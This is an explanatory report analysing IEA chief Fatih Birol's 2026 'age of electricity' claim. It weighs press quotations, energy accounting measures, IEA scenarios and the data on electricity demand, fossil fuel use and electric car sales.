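# Fatih Birol's "age of electricity" claim and the outlook for coal, oil and gas

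## What Birol said in November 2026 and the terms needed to read it

Fatih Birol is the executive director of the International Energy Agency (IEA), a Paris-based organisation that collects energy data and advises governments on energy policy. In November 2026 he told The Guardian that the world had left the era of coal, oil and gas and entered an "age of electricity". Fiona Harvey interviewed him at COP31, that year's United Nations climate summit, in Antalya, Turkey, and the newspaper reported the interview on 13 November. Electricity then met roughly a quarter of the world's energy needs and fossil fuels met most of the rest, so the claim cannot be a literal description of energy use at the time.

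Most of his case was about growth. According to bdnews24.com's *Electricity is becoming dominant energy source, says IEA chief* (2026), Birol said that the world had added about 5,000 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity over the past decade and would add around 12,000 GW over the next. He also said that "global electricity demand is growing three times faster than total energy demand", and attributed this to electric transport, data centres for artificial intelligence and air conditioning. He expected electric vehicles to make up a third of car sales in 2026, up from about 5% five years earlier.

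He argued from security as well. A country that makes its own electricity has less to fear from a jump in the price of imported fuel or a break in its supply, and the disruption of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz earlier in 2026 had brought both. Birol blamed Britain's high power prices on its dependence on imported gas. The remedy, he said, was "not importing more gas" but building more electricity at home. (In the published quotation the word "renewable" stands before "electricity" in square brackets, which is how newspapers mark a word that an editor has supplied.)

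### Quotation, paraphrase and headline

It is hard to tell whether Birol himself said that the world has moved beyond coal, oil and gas, the most striking statement in the coverage. The bdnews24.com report quotes only the words "the age of electricity" and paraphrases the rest. The Russian daily Kommersant, in *МЭА* (2026), printed the whole sentence as a quotation from Birol. Lenta.ru, in *В МЭА заявили об оставшейся позади эпохе нефти и газа* (2026), printed the same Russian sentence, word for word, without quotation marks. Both Russian outlets link to the Guardian article, so the simplest explanation, though only a guess, is that The Guardian's reporter wrote the sentence to sum up Birol's view and Kommersant presented it as a quotation.

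Both Russian outlets quote Birol making a more careful claim, that the world will go on using oil and gas but electricity is becoming the dominant source of energy. "Becoming" leaves the date open, and the change could take decades. Kommersant nevertheless ran the story under a headline that fossil fuels are no longer the dominant source of energy, which is a stronger claim than the quotation.

Birol had already shown that he meant the part about oil and gas. In July 2026, Lenta.ru recalled, he urged the European Union to rethink its moratorium on oil and gas drilling in the Arctic, arguing that every drop counted for Europe's energy security. He was unlikely to do this if he thought the world no longer needed oil.

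The reports also disagree about what will double. In Kommersant, Birol compares capacity. He says the 12,000 GW to come, which he calls a conservative estimate, is more than twice the 5,000 GW of the past decade (the ratio is 2.4). bdnews24.com opens by saying that electricity generation will grow more than twice as much over the next ten years as over the last ten. Lenta.ru reports that the world will produce twice as much electricity in the coming decade as in the previous one.

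These are three different forecasts. Capacity is the most power a plant can deliver at one moment, in gigawatts (GW). Generation is the electricity it produces over time, in terawatt-hours (TWh). A 1 GW plant running at full power for all 8,760 hours of a year would generate 8.76 TWh. Real plants generate less, and the fraction of that maximum they reach is their capacity factor. Solar panels have a low capacity factor because they produce nothing at night, so if most new capacity is solar, capacity additions can more than double without generation additions more than doubling.

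Lenta.ru's version is the easiest to rule out. If output grows at a steady rate, one decade's total is double the previous decade's only when that rate is about 7% a year. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* (2026) forecast demand growth of a little more than 3.5% a year. The outlets attribute the gigawatt figures to Birol himself, so his claim should be judged by those figures.

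The "three times faster" figure depends on the years chosen. Earlier in 2026, the IEA had put the multiple at 2.5 or more for the period to 2030. Two weeks after the Guardian interview, Birol told The New York Times that the world's total energy demand had stayed flat in 2026 while electricity demand rose by about 3% (Friedman, 2026, *Climate Talks Imploded, but the 'Age of Electricity' Rolls On*). The multiple has no finite value for that year alone because total demand didn't grow. More generally, weak growth in total energy demand raises the multiple even if electricity demand grows no faster.

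The reports also differ on electric car sales. In the bdnews24.com report, the IEA's figure of a 60% rise over nine months excludes China. Kommersant left out that restriction, which changes the meaning a good deal because China is the largest market for electric cars.

### Birol and the agency he leads

Governments created the IEA after the oil shock of 1973. Birol cited that history in Down To Earth's *World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) when he called for the same spirit against newer threats to supply. The agency's main annual report is the World Energy Outlook, which describes several possible energy futures. The 2026 edition came out six days after the Guardian report, with a press release, the IEA's *As an unprecedented shock reshapes the energy world*. Its full title adds that the shock's duration "will determine the scale of the change", which is much more conditional than anything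 in the interview.

The IEA lists 32 member countries, among them the United States, Japan, Germany and Turkey. Six more are joining, and another 14, including China and India, are associates. Saudi Arabia and Russia belong to none of these groups, which helps explain why large oil exporters do not treat the agency's projections as neutral.

Birol, who was born in Turkey, has led the IEA since 2015. In the TIME article *The Energy World Will Never Be the Same*, Worland (2026) writes that Birol advises presidents and energy ministers and that chief executives closely follow his view of the market. Birol also took part in COP31. The IEA called itself the "strategic partner" of the summit's presidency, which Turkey ran with Australia. Before the summit, as Friedman reported, Birol advised its presidents and travelled widely to promote the age of electricity, and the IEA's research was the basis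 for the proposal that electricity should meet 35% of the world's energy demand by 2035. The summit did not adopt the proposal.

When Birol announced the age of electricity to The Guardian, he was campaigning for governments to sign up to it. That is a reason to rely on the IEA's data rather than the slogan, but not to distrust the data itself, which outsiders can check and his opponents also use.

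### How the wording grew stronger

Birol used the phrase when he presented the World Energy Outlook in October 2024. He said that history had seen an Age of Coal and an Age of Oil, and that the world was now "moving at speed into the Age of Electricity" (Alonso, 2024, *'Age of Electricity' coming as fossil fuels set to peak*, AFP). EcoWatch quoted more of the statement, in which he said that earlier Outlooks had already made clear that the future was electric, and that everyone could now see it. People burned more coal even after the Age of Oil began. If the new age follows the same pattern, we can infer from its name which form of energy is leading, but not whether use of the others will fall.

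Birol was already making the security argument in 2024, well before the war on Iran. The IEA had defended its work to Republican US senators at a time when critics accused it of drifting from energy security into climate policy. Birol replied in his foreword that energy security "goes well beyond" guarding against the traditional risks to oil and gas supplies, according to Carbon Brief's *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030*.

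In November 2025, Birol recalled this description of a rapid shift and said it was now clear that the new age "has already arrived" (Argus Media, *Age of electricity has arrived*, 2025). In the main scenario of the Outlook he was presenting, coal demand had not yet peaked but would do so and start to fall before 2030, while oil and gas would level off and then decline slowly (O'Malley, *Fossil fuels to fall away as ‘age of electricity’ declared*, 2025).

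The wording then varied. The IEA wrote in *Electricity 2026* (2026), a report on power markets, that the age of electricity "gathers pace". In *Fatih Birol*, an article for the trade site BusinessGreen that seems to date from early 2026, Stone described Birol reflecting on electricity's emergence as the world's "dominant energy source", but also described the world as perhaps on the cusp of the new age. The idea of dominance was therefore circulating months before The Guardian printed it.

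Birol gave several interviews that autumn, and his claim varied slightly between them. On 26 October the French journal Le Grand Continent published *Le nouvel ordre énergétique mondial* (Bloj, 2026), an interview headed by his statement that the age of electricity was here, following the hegemony of oil. Much of the interview concerned the oil shock, with crude at 117 dollars and diesel at twice its pre-war price. On 10 November, in Euronews' *Energy boss Birol urges governments to accelerate global electrification at COP31* (2026), he urged governments to speed up electrification. On 13 November, the day of the Guardian report, he told Worland that he did not see "any credible pathway in which the world of energy is going back" to its state before the war.

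The TIME remark is the most modest of these, because a system can change permanently without electricity coming first in it. The Euronews appeal urges governments to move faster, which suggests the transition is unfinished. Only the Guardian version places the fossil era in the past. After the summit collapsed, Birol again described the direction of change, telling Friedman that the shift "is already happening in real life" and that markets would continue it whether or not governments had signed anything.

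In 2025, Birol declared that the age of electricity had arrived. Electricity made up about 23% of the energy delivered to the world's users that year, according to an IEA figure in Hürriyet Daily News' *Birol backs electrification push at COP31*.

### Primary, final and useful energy

A percentage of this kind depends on where in the energy chain one measures it. Primary energy is energy as it enters the system, such as crude oil, coal or electricity generated from sunlight. Final energy is what reaches the user, such as petrol at the pump or electricity at the socket. Refineries, power stations and transmission lines lose energy between these two stages; a coal plant loses more than half of its fuel's energy as heat to the air and cooling water. Useful energy is the motion, warmth, cooling or light that the user gets after further losses in the car, boiler or lamp.

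Electrification means replacing devices that burn fuel with electric ones, such as a petrol car with a battery car or a gas boiler with a heat pump. It raises electricity's share of final energy, but by less than one might expect, because electric devices waste less energy. According to the IEA, as Hürriyet Daily News reported, electric vehicles are two to four times as energy-efficient as the vehicles they replace. If the factor is three, and a petrol car and an electric car drive the same distance, the petrol car uses three units of final energy and the electric car uses one. Electricity then powers half of the driving but accounts for a quarter of the energy used.

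The choice of measure can therefore make the age of electricity look closer or further off. *IEA*, an analysis by Evans (2026) for the climate publication Carbon Brief, pointed out that the 2026 Outlook was the first to focus strongly on useful energy. The shift has a good physical justification, but it also gives electricity a larger share, so older and newer percentages are comparable only if both refer to the same stage.

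### The three scenarios

The IEA does not publish a single forecast. Evans describes three main scenarios in the 2026 Outlook:

- **Current Policies Scenario (CPS).** The IEA counts only the laws and measures that governments have already enacted. In effect, it assumes that they drop every plan still in preparation.
- **Stated Policies Scenario (STEPS).** The IEA adds policies that governments have worked out firmly but not yet put into force. A pledge with no policy behind it does not count.
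- **Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario (NZE).** The modellers start from a target, warming of 1.5°C in 2100, and work back to what would have to happen to meet it.

The outlook differs greatly between CPS and STEPS. In the 2025 edition, oil demand rises to 113 million barrels a day by 2050 under CPS but peaks at 102 million by 2030 under STEPS, according to The Irish Times' *Oil and gas demand to rise for 25 years without global change* (2025). Much of the gap comes from electric cars, which level off at about 40% of the market in CPS but reach half of all sales in 2035 in STEPS.

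Birol declined to say which scenario was more likely. He told reporters that the agency attaches no probabilities to them: "We just put the scenarios on the table." That makes sense for a body whose members disagree about climate policy, but it means a phrase such as "the IEA expects" is incomplete without a named scenario. The accounts of the Guardian interview give no scenario for the 12,000 GW figure.

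### Three ways to read the claim

Electricity is an energy carrier that people have to make from other sources, including coal and gas, so Kommersant's headline is imprecise in suggesting that it is already the world's largest source of energy. The International Renewable Energy Agency, a separate body that promotes renewables, used the more exact term in a passage that COP30's *Energy transition* reproduces. In its scenario for limiting warming to 1.5°C, electricity becomes the dominant energy carrier in 2050, when it passes 50% of final energy. By that standard, even an organisation that wants a fast transition puts dominance a quarter of a century away. The date would be earlier if electricity only had to exceed each rival fuel individually.

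**Electricity accounts for most of the growth in energy use.** Birol's quoted words support this reading best. Electricity's share of the growth equals its share of energy use multiplied by the ratio of its growth rate to that of energy use as a whole. With a 23% share of energy use and a ratio of 3, electricity accounts for about 69% of the growth. At the same share, any ratio above about 2.2 would give it more than half. The calculation treats both growth rates as rates of final energy, which Birol did not specify.

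The growth figures do not show that **fossil fuel use has begun to fall**, although saying that the world has left the era of coal, oil and gas suggests at least this much. If total energy use rises by 1% in a year and electricity by 3%, all other energy use still rises by about 0.4%. For other energy use to fall while the total grows, electricity would have to grow more than 4.3 times as fast as the total, well above the ratio Birol gave. Part of the growth in electricity can also come from burning more coal and gas in power stations.

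The year 2026 is a special case. With total demand flat and electricity up by about 3%, the same arithmetic implies that demand for all other energy fell by about 0.9%. But Friedman reported that Birol attributed the flat total in large part to lost oil supplies and the high fuel prices caused by the war. People who cut back because fuel is scarce or expensive may start buying it again when oil shipments resume.

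## How much of the world's energy is electric and how much is fossil

Electricity is not yet the world's largest source of energy. Fossil fuels supply about 80% of primary energy, while electricity makes up about 23% of final energy, and power stations produce more than half of that electricity from fossil fuels. Russian headlines gave the opposite impression, and so did *Cop31* (Harvey, 2026), the interview report published in the Irish Examiner, which has the summary line "Fossil fuels no longer dominant energy source". None of the usual measures supports that line, although electricity comes much closer to leading in useful energy than in primary or final energy.

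### Why the published shares differ

Fossil fuels make up around 80% of global energy consumption, according to energy researcher Jan Rosenow's *Electrofficiency and the Primary Energy Fallacy* (2026). Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* cites an annual statistical review that puts their share of primary energy at 86% in 2025, a record low.

The 86% and 80% shares represent similar amounts of fossil energy because they are shares of different totals. The review's world total is a little over 600 exajoules (EJ), where 1 EJ is about 278 TWh. The IEA's is 670 EJ, as quoted by the energy consultant Kees van der Leun (2026) in *Useful energy demand (IEA)*. Fossil energy is therefore about 516 EJ in the review and 536 EJ in the IEA's count, a difference of only 4%. Most of the gap between the totals is in non-fossil energy, which is 84 EJ in the review and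 134 EJ in the IEA's count. The most likely reason is that the IEA includes firewood, dung and other solid bioenergy, while reviews of commercially traded fuels tend to leave them out.

For electricity, published shares of final energy run from about 21% to 25%. The IEA's 23%, repeated by Das, in *Cost-effective electrification could raise electricity share to 35 per cent by 2035*, is the figure to use for most purposes. But one can get the whole range out of the IEA's own numbers for 2025:

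- Electricity demand grew by about 800 TWh, or around 3%, according to the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*. That implies total demand of about 27,500 TWh, or 99 EJ, which is 21% of the roughly 470 EJ that reached users.
- Solar panels generated nearly 2,700 TWh, a little over 8% of all electricity. That implies total generation of about 32,500 TWh, or 117 EJ, which is 25% of the same 470 EJ.

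Generation exceeds demand because power stations use some of their own output and power lines lose some. Both results are rough because they are calculated from rounded percentages.

Electricity's share of final energy also depends on whether the total includes the oil and gas that factories turn into plastics and fertiliser instead of burning. Leaving them out makes the share higher. The share also changes slightly from year to year. If electricity grows by 3% a year and all energy by 1.3%, a 23% share rises by about 0.4 percentage points annually, so a figure two or three years old will be about a point too low.

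Fossil fuels generated about 58% of the world's electricity in 2025, based on the IEA's *Electricity 2026*, which put renewables and nuclear together at 42%. Coal was still the largest single source, but renewables as a group may already have overtaken it. The agency's mid-year update, as summarised by REGlobal, expected renewables to generate more than coal in 2026.

### What 100 units of final energy rest on

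Electricity is a carrier that can be generated from fossil fuels, so its share of the world's energy overlaps with the fossil share. *Electricity is becoming dominant energy source, says IEA chief* treats the two as separate when it gives electricity a quarter of the world's energy needs and fossil fuels "the remaining three-quarters". Taken literally, that would mean that no power station burns coal and nobody cooks with wood. In its guide to energy balances, the tables that track fuels from supply to use, the IEA warns against this kind of reading, which takes a line or column without regard to the framework around it.

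Of every 100 units of final energy, about 23 reach users as electricity. At the 2025 power mix, fossil-fuelled plants generated 13 of these and renewables and nuclear the other 10. The remaining 77 units reach users mainly as fuel, such as petrol, gas for boilers, coal for steelworks and wood for stoves. This example assumes that 10 of these 77 units are bioenergy and other non-fossil heat, which is reasonable given how much solid bioenergy the IEA counts.

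| How the energy reaches the user | Units | From fossil fuels | From other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly, mainly as fuel | 77 | 67 | 10 |
| As electricity | 23 | 13 | 10 |
| **Total** | **100** | **80** | **20** |

About 80 units therefore come from fossil fuels. Without bioenergy, the fossil total would be 90, and each unit of bioenergy lowers it by one. The table also leaves out the heat lost at power stations. A plant that loses half its heat burns two units of fuel for each unit of electricity, so the 13 units of fossil electricity took at least 26 units of coal, gas and oil.

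Electrifying everything would not by itself end the use of fossil fuels. With the 2025 power mix, a world that ran entirely on electricity would still get 58% of it from fossil-fuelled plants. It therefore matters whether people say that electricity or renewables will lead, because of the two, only renewables are an energy source. Evans reports from the 2026 Outlook that renewables will become the world's largest source only in the early 2040s.

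### Useful energy

The best case for putting electricity first rests on measuring the services people get from energy. The IEA's *Why ‘useful energy’ is key to understanding global energy trends*, a commentary published to explain the new emphasis in the 2026 Outlook, is the source of the figures van der Leun quotes. In 2025 the world used 670 EJ of primary energy. About 470 EJ of it reached users, whose equipment turned it into around 275 EJ of motion, heat, cooling and other services. About 200 EJ was therefore lost before delivery and another 195 EJ in engines, boilers and appliances, leaving people with 41% of the original energy.

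Electricity supplies 23% of final energy but more than 35% of useful energy, according to EcoPortal's *La AIE propone medir la energía útil* (2026). That is about 108 EJ of final energy and 96 EJ of useful energy, so electric equipment converts an average of roughly 89% of its input into useful energy. All other final energy, about 362 EJ, yields 179 EJ of useful energy, or 49%. A unit of electricity therefore provides about 1.8 times as much useful energy as a unit of fuel.

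The target that failed at COP31 was for electricity to supply 35% of final energy. If both averages stayed where they are, that would be about 49% of useful energy.

Electricity is probably already the largest single carrier of useful energy. It delivers a little over 35%, so another carrier would have to supply more than half of the rest to exceed it. Oil is the most obvious candidate, but much of it is burned in car and lorry engines, which waste most of its energy. This is the most charitable version of the claim that electricity has become dominant, and it is a reasonable one. It does not show that the fossil era is over, because only about 15% of useful energy is electricity from renewables or nuclear.

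Useful energy can't be metered, so the IEA estimates it with its Global Energy and Climate Model, which contains data on more than 200 technologies that turn energy into services. Van der Leun notes that ordinary energy statistics are not enough to derive it. The result depends on what the modellers assume about factors such as the age of the world's boilers or the way people drive. CleanTechnica (2026) acknowledged this in a July article supporting the measure. It predicted that analysts would argue about vehicle efficiency, industrial heat and heat pump performance, and that the estimates would need country-specific adjustments and confidence ranges. It still preferred those arguments to treating final energy as a guide to how much service had moved from combustion to electricity, and called for a table of useful energy beside the COP31 target.

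Van der Leun raises a different problem, which is that measures of useful energy account for losses inside a machine but not for whether the machine was a sensible choice. If someone drives a heavy electric SUV a short distance, all the energy that moves it counts as useful. An electric bicycle would cover the same distance with a fraction of the electricity, and the statistics would record less useful energy even though the person arrived at the same place.

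Walter, Bond and colleagues (2026) published such an account in February, before the IEA did. They combined the IEA's final-energy data with conversion factors from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research institute in Austria. They argued that most analysts count energy from the supplier's side and so miss large changes on the consumer's side. They described four contests for the future of energy and said electric technology was "clearly winning" two and about to win a third. Their account is as much a forecast as a measurement, and because it uses the IEA's data, it is only partly independent of the agency's own estimate.

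### A car, a boiler and the power plant behind them

The advantage of electricity varies with the device and the power plant, and averages don't show this variation. *Electrification and not electrification* (Van der Leun, 2026) says that petrol and diesel engines are often only around 25% efficient, while an electric motor can reach 90%. At 25% efficiency, a petrol car needs 40 kWh of fuel to produce 10 kWh of motion. A fairer figure for the electric car is 80%, which allows for losses in the charger and battery, so it needs 12.5 kWh of electricity for the same motion. The petrol car therefore uses 3.2 times as much energy, which is within the IEA's range.

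Suppose next that the electricity comes from a gas plant that turns half of its fuel's energy into power (again an assumed round number). The plant burns 25 kWh of gas to supply the car, 15 kWh less than the petrol car used, so the saving falls from 69% to 38%. If the plant were only 31% efficient, there would be no saving, because generating 12.5 kWh of electricity would take 40 kWh of fuel.

A coal plant at 40% efficiency would burn about 31 kWh of coal for the same trip. Coal also releases roughly a third more carbon dioxide than petrol per unit of energy, which is enough to cancel the electric car's climate benefit. The owner still has a more efficient car, and a country with its own coal still imports less oil.

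Heating efficiency varies even more. The Energy Institute's *The A to Z of the Energy Transition* gives a gas boiler an efficiency of 80–90% and a heat pump 300–400%. A heat pump can exceed 100% because it uses electricity to move heat into the building from the air or ground outside, so it delivers more energy as heat than it uses as electricity. An ordinary electric heater delivers one unit of heat per unit of electricity.

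| To deliver 10 kWh | Energy the user buys | Fuel burned if a 50% efficient gas plant makes the electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Motion, petrol car (25%) | 40 kWh of petrol | 40 kWh of petrol |
| Motion, electric car (80%) | 12.5 kWh of electricity | 25 kWh of gas |
| Heat, gas boiler (85%) | 11.8 kWh of gas | 11.8 kWh of gas |
| Heat, heat pump (300%) | 3.3 kWh of electricity | 6.7 kWh of gas |
| Heat, plain electric heater (100%) | 10 kWh of electricity | 20 kWh of gas |

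(These sums ignore the energy that refineries, pipelines and power lines use or lose.)

If gas generates all the electricity, replacing a gas boiler with a heat pump still cuts gas use by more than 40%, while replacing it with a plain electric heater raises gas use by 70%. Both changes raise electricity's share of final energy, so both would count toward the 35% target.

Wind and solar power burn no fuel, so statisticians normally count the electricity itself as the primary energy. Running on solar power, the electric car therefore uses 12.5 kWh of primary energy to do what takes 40 kWh of petrol. Rosenow writes that clean energy does not have to replace the heat that engines and power stations throw away, so the 80% fossil share does not show that replacing fossil fuels is unrealistic, as people often claim. His title calls this mistake the "primary energy fallacy". Carbon Brief estimates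 that combustion wastes roughly two-thirds of fossil energy. Rosenow calculates that an electrified system could provide today's services with 61% less waste and "nearly half the primary energy".

He is right that the 80% figure exaggerates the size of the job. But it is an accurate guide to how much coal, oil and gas people were still extracting and burning, which is the information needed to judge whether the fossil era has ended.

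### What grew in 2025

World energy demand rose by 1.3%, or 8 EJ, in 2025, after a 2% rise in 2024, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026*. Solar power supplied more than a quarter of the increase, the first time on record that a modern renewable source contributed the most. Gas came next with 17%, and oil supplied about 15%. Renewables and nuclear together met nearly 60% of the growth.

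All three fossil fuels grew, though more slowly than total demand:

| Fuel | Growth in 2024 | Growth in 2025 | What influenced 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 1.4% | 0.4% | Cooler weather and more renewables in Asia, against more coal power in the United States |
| Gas | 2.8% | 1% | High prices, against a cold winter in advanced economies |
| Oil | Faster than in 2025 | 0.7% | Petrochemicals and aviation, while electric cars held back road fuel |

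Coal, oil and gas together added about 3.3 EJ to a base of some 530 EJ. This growth of around 0.6% was half the rate for total energy demand, which implies that the fossil share fell by about half a percentage point. Energy-related carbon dioxide emissions rose by 0.4% to a record of more than 38 billion tonnes. The statistical review that Carbon Brief used showed faster growth in total supply, 1.7%, but it also showed fossil fuel use rising, with coal, oil and gas each reaching an all-time high. Nuclear, hydropower and the other renewables reached all-time highs too.

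Power stations were the exception, as their fossil generation fell slightly because renewable and nuclear output grew by more than the world's total generation did. Coal-fired output fell for the first time since 2019, excluding the pandemic year of 2020, with drops of about 1.5% in China and 3% in India.

Under the heading "2025 data confirm the arrival of the Age of Electricity", the IEA cited as evidence that electricity demand had grown about 2.3 times as fast as total energy demand. That ratio implies that electricity accounted for about 53% of the growth in energy use, whereas Birol's "three times faster" would imply 69%.

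### Energy addition

Daniel Yergin, a historian of the oil industry, and others describe this pattern as energy addition, as opposed to an energy transition. Their argument is historical. People kept burning wood when coal arrived and burned more coal after oil arrived, because each new source served new demand and the old ones went on serving theirs. On this view solar power is the latest layer. IENE (2025), a publication of an energy institute in Athens, put the position bluntly when it wrote that the transition was "faltering" and that "all forms of energy are still needed". It also doubted that the IEA's scenarios were realistic. (Hellenic Petroleum, a Greek oil refiner, sponsored that issue, which is worth knowing but doesn't settle whether the argument is right.)

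In *After the Buildout*, the newsletter writer orestisdel accepts that clean technologies have changed what meets new demand, but points out that meeting most of the growth "is not the same thing as reducing the existing fossil stock". The 2025 data fit this view well. The IEA expects renewables and nuclear to reach 50% of the power mix by 2030, which would reduce the fossil share from about 58% to 50%. It also expects electricity demand to grow by more than 3.5% a year, which would make the total about 19% larger after five years. Half of that larger total is slightly more than 58% of the present one, so power stations could burn about as much fossil fuel in 2030 as in 2025.

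Those who expect a decline reply that growth must slow before it can reverse, and that it has slowed. Coal's growth rate fell by more than two-thirds in a year, and that of gas by almost as much. The IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* adds that the low-emissions technologies installed since 2019 now avoid fossil fuel use equal to Latin America's entire energy demand, compared with a world in which nobody had built them. Clean energy has therefore replaced fossil fuels that people would otherwise have burned, so "addition" is an incomplete description even while total fossil fuel use rises.

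A single year's slowdown is weak evidence on its own. The economy grew a little more slowly in 2025, and milder heat in India and Southeast Asia reduced the need for cooling. The IEA calculates that coal would have grown by 0.5% instead of 0.4% without the cooler conditions. Temperature also raised gas demand, and the IEA attributes more than 16 billion of the 40 billion cubic metres of extra demand to it. Earlier pauses have misled people. The title of Carbon Brief's article on the IEA's 2018 Outlook suggested that global coal use might have peaked, but coal use was at a record seven years later.

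Fossil fuel use falls when clean energy supply grows by more in a year than total energy demand. In 2025 clean sources added about 4.8 EJ and demand rose by 8 EJ, so at the same demand growth they would have had to add two-thirds more to keep up. The real gap is smaller because of how statisticians count primary energy. Solar's additional 600 TWh is counted as 2.2 EJ, but a coal plant at 40% efficiency would have burned 5.4 EJ to generate the same electricity. Replacing coal power with solar therefore also reduces total primary demand, so clean sources need to add less for fossil fuel use to fall.

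Fossil fuel use stopped growing in power generation in 2025, but not in the rest of the energy system. Besides improving efficiency, electrification therefore moves demand from cars and boilers that can only burn fuel to a sector where fossil use is no longer growing. The risk is that electricity demand then rises faster than clean generation can grow. Electrification also has limits, since most of the growth in oil demand came from aircraft and from factories that use oil as a raw material, which battery cars do not affect.

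## What is raising electricity demand and what 12,000 gigawatts would supply

The world used about 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025. The IEA's mid-year forecast, *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026), put growth at 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027. *Electricity 2026* projected average growth of 3.6% a year until 2030. At that rate, demand would rise by roughly 1,100 TWh a year, about 50% more than the average annual increase over the past decade, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*.

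Recent forecasts have been slightly too high. The IEA's *Global electricity demand to keep growing robustly through 2026 despite economic headwinds*, published in mid-2025, predicted growth of 3.3% for that year and 3.7% for 2026. Demand actually grew 3% in 2025, and in late November Birol gave Friedman an estimate of about 3% for 2026 as well. Unusual events explain part of both misses. An early monsoon held India's growth to 1.6% in 2025, and in 2026 Pakistan and Bangladesh cut their consumption because they rely on imported gas, which had become scarce and expensive. But growth shows little sign yet of accelerating. Van der Leun's *World electricity supply and demand* (2026) puts underlying growth, corrected for heatwaves and the leap year, at around 3.3% in 2024 and 3% in 2025.

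If electricity demand grows by 3.6% a year instead of 3%, the difference after ten years is about 2,300 TWh a year, not far below what all the world's solar panels produced in 2025.

### Electricity's share of the growth

Even at the lower rate, electricity probably accounts for most of the growth in energy use. The IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage*, the summary of the 2025 Outlook, shows electricity demand rising by around 40% by 2035 in both CPS and STEPS. Total energy demand rises by 15% in CPS and 8% in STEPS, so electricity demand grows 2.7 times as fast as the total in CPS and 5 times as fast in STEPS. Multiplying these ratios by electricity's share of final energy, which the Outlook puts at 21%, gives electricity's share of the growth as 56% in CPS and 105% in STEPS.

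A result above 100% means that all other energy use falls slightly. This result is too close to 100% to rely on, because the 8% refers to primary energy. Final energy probably grows by more than 8%, since power stations lose less heat as solar replaces coal. The calculation supports Birol's point about growth in both scenarios, but direct use of fuel comes close to falling only in STEPS.

The same figures imply that electricity's share of final energy would reach about 26% in CPS and 27% in STEPS by 2035. Starting from the newer figure of 23%, the shares would be 28% and 30%. Birol told Friedman that the share would reach 32.2% if countries enacted their combined commitments, a figure he called "very close" to the 35% target. Most of the gap between 27% and 32% therefore depends on policies that the 2025 scenarios did not count.

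### Which uses and which countries

In CPS, demand grows by almost 1,000 TWh a year to 2035, and cooling and appliances together account for 30% of the increase, according to a summary by the International Institute of Refrigeration. Over the eleven years from 2024 that is about 11,000 TWh. Combining it with the IEA's figures for vehicles and data centres gives a rough division:

| Use | Added by 2035 | Share of growth |
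|---|---|---|
| Air conditioning | Almost 1,500 TWh | 14% |
| Fridges, washing machines and other appliances | About 1,800 TWh | 16% |
| Electric vehicles | About 1,250 TWh | 11% |
| Data centres | Less than 1,100 TWh | Under 10% |
| Industry, electric heating and other uses | At least 5,300 TWh | About half |

Data centres account for less than a tenth of the growth in electricity demand but get much more attention than industry, mainly because companies build them close together in a few places. Light industry and advanced manufacturing run mostly on electric motors and electronics, so their electricity use rises with their output. China is the clearest example. The IEA attributed the country's faster demand growth in 2026 to manufacturing and vehicle charging.

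The next table combines the IEA's growth forecasts for 2026 with round estimates of how much of the world's electricity each economy uses.

| Economy | Growth in 2026 | Share of world demand | Share of world growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.5% | 33% | 50% |
| India | 7% | 6% | 12% |
| United States | Close to 2% | 15% | 8% |
| European Union | 2% | 9% | 5% |
| All others | About 2.4% | 37% | 25% |

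China accounts for half of the growth in electricity demand, a little less than the 60% it has contributed since 2010. The IEA expects India, Southeast Asia, the Middle East, Latin America and Africa to together become the main source of growth, although none is likely to match China's expansion alone. Emerging economies, including China, account for nearly 80% of the additional consumption to 2030, according to REGlobal. Growth in the United States and Europe is lower, at 2%.

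### Air conditioning

Rising incomes and hotter weather both lead people to buy air conditioners. Birol mentioned both reasons to The Guardian, and the IEA estimates their effects separately. In STEPS, rising incomes add around 330 GW to the world's peak electricity demand by 2035, about twice the 170 GW added by higher temperatures. Air conditioning would therefore keep spreading even if temperatures stopped rising.

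Peak demand is the most electricity that users draw at one moment. Air conditioners raise it sharply because people across a city switch them on at the same time in a heatwave. An extra 1,500 TWh over a year averages about 170 GW, but the peak rises by 500 GW. (The energy figure comes from CPS and the peak from STEPS, so the comparison is approximate.) Power companies would have to build plants, lines or batteries for that peak and leave much of this equipment idle for most of the year. More efficient air conditioners would lower the peak, and shops in every market already sell models that use far less electricity than the average one sold, at little or no extra cost.

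In the 2026 Outlook, cooling accounts for 40% of the growth in useful energy over the next decade, according to Evans. Its share of the growth in electricity demand is 14%. The figures come from different editions, but most of the gap arises because air conditioners, like heat pumps, deliver several units of useful energy for each unit of electricity.

### From 5% of car sales to a third

Birol compares electric cars' share of sales in 2026, a third, with about 5% five years earlier. Both figures slightly overstate the growth. Electric car sales rose by about 3.5 million in each of the five years to 2025, when they passed 20 million and made up a quarter of the market, according to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026). Subtracting those increases gives around 3 million sales in 2020 and 6.5 million in 2021. In a market of 80 million cars, that is about 4% and 8%, so the 5% fits 2020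 better than 2021.

The IEA first expected electric cars to take 28% of the market in 2026. Its *Electric Car Markets in a Time of Uncertainty* (2026) raised this to 29% after the first half of the year. Part of the increase comes from weak sales of other cars. Total car sales fell by around 5% in the first half, and by more than 20% in China. Electric cars could therefore gain market share in China even though the IEA expected their sales there to be no higher than in 2025.

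The reported 60% rise in electric car sales over nine months cannot be worldwide. Global sales were about 3.9 million in the first quarter of 2026 and 35% higher in the second, for a total of roughly 9.2 million, slightly fewer than in the first half of 2025. For the nine-month total to be 60% above the previous year's, third-quarter sales would have had to reach about 14 million, and the usual figure is between 5 and 6 million. *Electricity is becoming dominant energy source, says IEA chief* limits the rise to markets outside China, which must be correct.

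A 60% rise in electric car sales outside China is possible, but it is faster than the IEA expected at mid-year. About 13 million of the 20 million electric cars sold in 2025 were sold in China, an estimate based on its market share and the size of its car market. The IEA forecast 10% growth worldwide and none in China, which implies that sales elsewhere would rise by about 2 million, or roughly 30%. If they rose by 60% over the full year, the world total would be about 24 million in a market of about 76 million, or 32%. That is close to Birol's "third", so his two figures are consistent, and he may have had newer data than the IEA had published.

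Prices and rules explain much of the difference between countries:

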